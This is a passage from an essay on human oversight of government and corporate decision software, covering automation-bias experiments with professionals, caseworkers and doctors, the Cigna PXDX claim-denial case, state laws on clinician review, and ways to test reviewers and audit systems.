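Much of the current debate starts from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee software in government. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

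Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. Police in London who monitored live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges tended to make the opposite mistake, often overriding a program's advice to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Training did not eliminate automation bias, and explanations of the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. Green found one encouraging case, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

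He also argued that ineffective oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about bad software and shifts blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective was in much the same position as the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone.

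Green proposed that an agency should have to justify its software in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the software until it had approval. The weakness is that officials working without software face no such test, so a slow and inconsistent office could carry on as before because nobody had justified the software.

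### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The largest of the recent experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

Researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay money. They trained models to predict who would do well. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw twelve pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

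One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not work. People deciding alone had favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one.

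The reviewers did not follow either model very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, and with the models' help they earned no more than people working alone. So they ignored much of the useful advice and still adopted some of the prejudice.

The stakes were only a few euros, and adding up numbers for five minutes is not much like a real job. The generic model was also more accurate on the data used to build it (about 91%, against 85% for the fair one), which gave participants a financial reason to follow it. Still, many real employers face the same conflict between profit and fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. The European Commission (2025) concluded in a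 summary of the work that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Caseworkers and doctors with language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities who help people apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

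Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76%. That was 27 points higher than the control group, but about 20 points lower than they would have scored by copying the chatbot's suggestions.

Wrong chatbot suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by about 18 percentage points, from a base of 38%, on the questions where the researchers tested them. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which 75% of the control group answered correctly, compared with only 30% of those who saw a wrong suggestion. The caseworkers' opinion of their chatbot had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.04). The caseworkers were generalists answering hard questions, so an officer who applied one set of rules every day might well do better.

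Doctors were better at judging the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and uses a language model to write a response. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

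That is a good result for CORA as an adviser, but it is less encouraging about doctors' ability to check an AI. The figures imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of its advice. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it had been right.

Citations strongly influenced whether doctors kept a correct initial answer after CORA gave a wrong one. When they thought none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did support it. The numbers are small, and the comparison was not randomised because the doctors judged the sources themselves. But an official who signs a well-referenced draft also risks accepting an error because the citations seem to support it.

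Two trials deliberately introduced errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice, while the other half had advice with serious mistakes in three cases. The second group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower after adjustment. Using the advice was optional, though about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

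The other trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors received advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, and the advice again had errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that three other language models gave the advice. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be small.

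People seem to do best when they can check the software's claim directly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. An AI assistant pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the court papers. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and spent 24% to 34% less time on each requirement. Reviewers could find these facts in the file, but they can't look up whether a post is likely to cause a riot.

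A clearer display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's mistakes faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied content moderation by having 50 people judge real disputes between customers and merchants on a Chinese review platform. People working alone showed several biases towards the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI reduced most of these biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The suggestions were based on human moderators' work, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they believe is from AI, but provides little evidence about the quality of any particular model.

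### The doctors at Cigna

In 2023 the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PXDX program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests the company would pay for. When they did not match, doctors signed off the refusals in batches.

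At about 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of roughly sixty full-time doctors over the two months. The Home Secretary spent longer on each wiretap order, an estimated 77 seconds.

Cigna rejected this account. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson says PXDX speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests. But Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that the company had been paying these claims before it introduced the system, and called PXDX "a system built to deny claims".

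The chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the report, noting that in another of the company's programmes about 80% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, as with appeals against platforms, but the figure is hard to reconcile with careful review.

Cigna's more individualized reviews were also quick. A 2024 investigation, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes dashboards with a four-minute target for approving or refusing a treatment in advance. Colleagues told Day, a medical director whom Cigna had pressed to work faster, "We can't do these cases in four minutes."

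### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

When Cigna was using PXDX, California already required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical necessity. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica he found it hard to imagine how a review lasting seconds could comply. Requiring a clinician was right, but the rule didn't specify in enough detail what the clinician had to do.

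The state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is more specific and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The Act also bars software from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and requires insurers to review its performance periodically. It covers refusals to pay after treatment as well as refusals in advance.

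This is a deciding role, in the sense used for the Indian posts. An insurer may still let software approve claims on its own, sort the files and find the relevant records. The restriction applies where a mistake would deprive the patient of treatment or money, which seems sensible.

Other states word their rules differently. Texas bars an automated system from making a refusal "wholly or partly", though it allows software for administrative support. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Nebraska only prohibits AI from being the sole basis for a refusal. An insurer could meet Nebraska's rule with much less human work than Arizona's.

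None of these laws sets a minimum time per case. A doctor could glance at the patient's history and click to sign off, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the doctor had not considered it. Federal law governs the health plans that many large American employers fund themselves, and state insurance laws generally don't apply to them.

No study seems to have measured whether the laws have changed refusals. California would be a good place to study this, because it publishes the results of independent medical reviews, in which outside doctors reconsider an insurer's decision. If insurers' clinicians have begun to read the files properly, outside reviewers should overturn a smaller share of refusals than before 2025. A fall in the number of refusals would be weaker evidence, since changes in medical costs or an insurer's policies could also explain it.

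### What a reviewer needs

The experiments and the Cigna case point to five conditions for useful review. An employer or regulator can measure each of them.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Minutes spent on each file, by difficulty | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones |
| Independent information | How often reviewers open evidence beyond the software's summary | Reviewers see only a score and a recommendation |
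| Authority to reverse | Share of attempted reversals that take effect | Managers routinely restore the software's result |
| Feedback on errors | Share of reviews that someone checks later, and how soon the reviewer hears | Experienced reviewers catch no more errors than new ones |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Pay, ratings and targets of reviewers who often reverse, compared with colleagues on similar cases | Careful reviewers miss their targets |

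Review time is the easiest thing to measure, but it doesn't guarantee a good review. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, and the chatbot's wrong advice still misled them.

Independent information probably matters more. A doctor who can examine the patient has information that isn't in the notes given to a model, whereas the dermatologists in the CORA study had the same written question as the software. A simple improvement is for reviewers to record a provisional answer before they see the recommendation, which helped in experiments Green cites. For a grievance officer, this would mean reading the user's explanation and the removed post before seeing the software's recommendation.

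Pressure to disagree can also distort review. Some guidance treats a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software as a rubber stamp. If a company responds by expecting every reviewer to reverse 5% of cases, its staff will find 5% to reverse, whether or not the software was wrong.

### Planted errors and reversal rates

Inserting known mistakes is the most direct test, because the employer knows the right answer. Suppose Nadia's employer puts one wrong recommendation a day into her queue, and she catches 45 of the first 50. Her true catch rate is then probably between 78% and 97%. If the test had ended after ten, with nine caught, the range would be about 55% to nearly 100%, too wide to be much use. The employer must also plant some correct recommendations that look suspicious, to learn how often she reverses good ones.

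The tests should resemble the job. In the two trials with doctors, half the cases contained errors, and a person who meets an error in every second file is likely to stay alert. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that high accuracy can make the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed. Planting one mistake among 200 files would be a much harder and more realistic test than planting three among six.

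Data on appeal reversals is easier to collect but harder to interpret. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them in the Act's first two years. Appeals can therefore change outcomes on a very large scale, but the figure doesn't show how many of the reversals a person made, since platforms also use software to handle complaints.

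*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites a Commission figure that outside bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, out of more than 1,800 disputes. The paper argues that a platform's own reversals understate its errors, because the platform had defended at least some bad decisions.

The disagreement rate also depends on which cases are counted. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could review the content. Adding the 7,378 cases it decided for the user because the platform had sent no content raises the figure to 88%. Only the 59% figure is evidence of the quality of the platforms' judgement. The rate for suspended accounts was 35%, but that is based on fewer than 150 decisions, out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

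A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, as WhatsApp's figures in India showed. To find out whether a platform is usually right or just unwilling to reverse itself, qualified people have to decide a random sample of cases again, including ones nobody appealed, without seeing the first result. India's Grievance Appellate Committees could do this with their own closed appeals.

### Auditing the system instead

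A more radical idea, suggested by this kind of sampling, is to audit the whole system instead of reviewing individual cases. The argument for this gets stronger as software improves. If the delivery company's software were wrong once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who caught 60% of its errors would reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly reversed fewer than about six in 10,000 of its correct results, and few people are that consistent.

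Inconsistency is one of the main problems with human decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of American bail decisions in which a model trained only to predict what judges would do was better at reducing crime than the judges were. This is probably because the model copied their general approach without their daily variation. Having a judge check each result could bring that variation back.

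An audit can also reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see. Nadia might approve every closure in good faith and never notice that the software wrongly flags couriers with foreign names twice as often as other couriers. Audits are also cheap. At twenty minutes a file, one person could examine a random 20 of her 200 daily closures. Over a year, that makes 4,400 files, enough to estimate an error rate of around 3% to within half a percentage point. The company could spend the savings on fixing the software, or on proper hearings for couriers who object.

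Accuracy is only part of what people want from a decision. Learning that the software is right 97% of the time doesn't help a courier whose account it wrongly closed. She wants someone to look at her case and either restore the account or give her a reason she can dispute. She may also want to know who is responsible. Greater accuracy also doesn't give a program a power that a statute reserves for an official.

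Some legal requirements for human involvement are compatible with audits. A named officer can be responsible for the whole system, as Britain's social security law already allows, and a person can hear contested cases. That arrangement would suit spam bans, faked deliveries or the expiry of a wiretap order, where an auditor can determine the right result from the evidence.

Auditing suits the wiretap order itself much less. An audit has to compare the software's answers with correct ones, and there is no established correct answer to whether public safety justifies listening to a particular person's calls. The auditor would only be comparing the software's answer with another official's opinion. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, acknowledges the same difficulty in its own small experiment, which counted an output as correct if it matched labels that people had assigned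 and might have got wrong. The target of a secret order also cannot complain. The case for a human decision is strong here, provided the official has enough time to make one.

Many offices will probably end up between the two, with software deciding the clear cases and passing doubtful ones to people. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight then depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the software wrongly decides a case it classes as clear, no reviewer will see the mistake. The simplest protection is to also send reviewers a random sample of the clear cases, mixed in with the doubtful ones so that they can't tell which are which.
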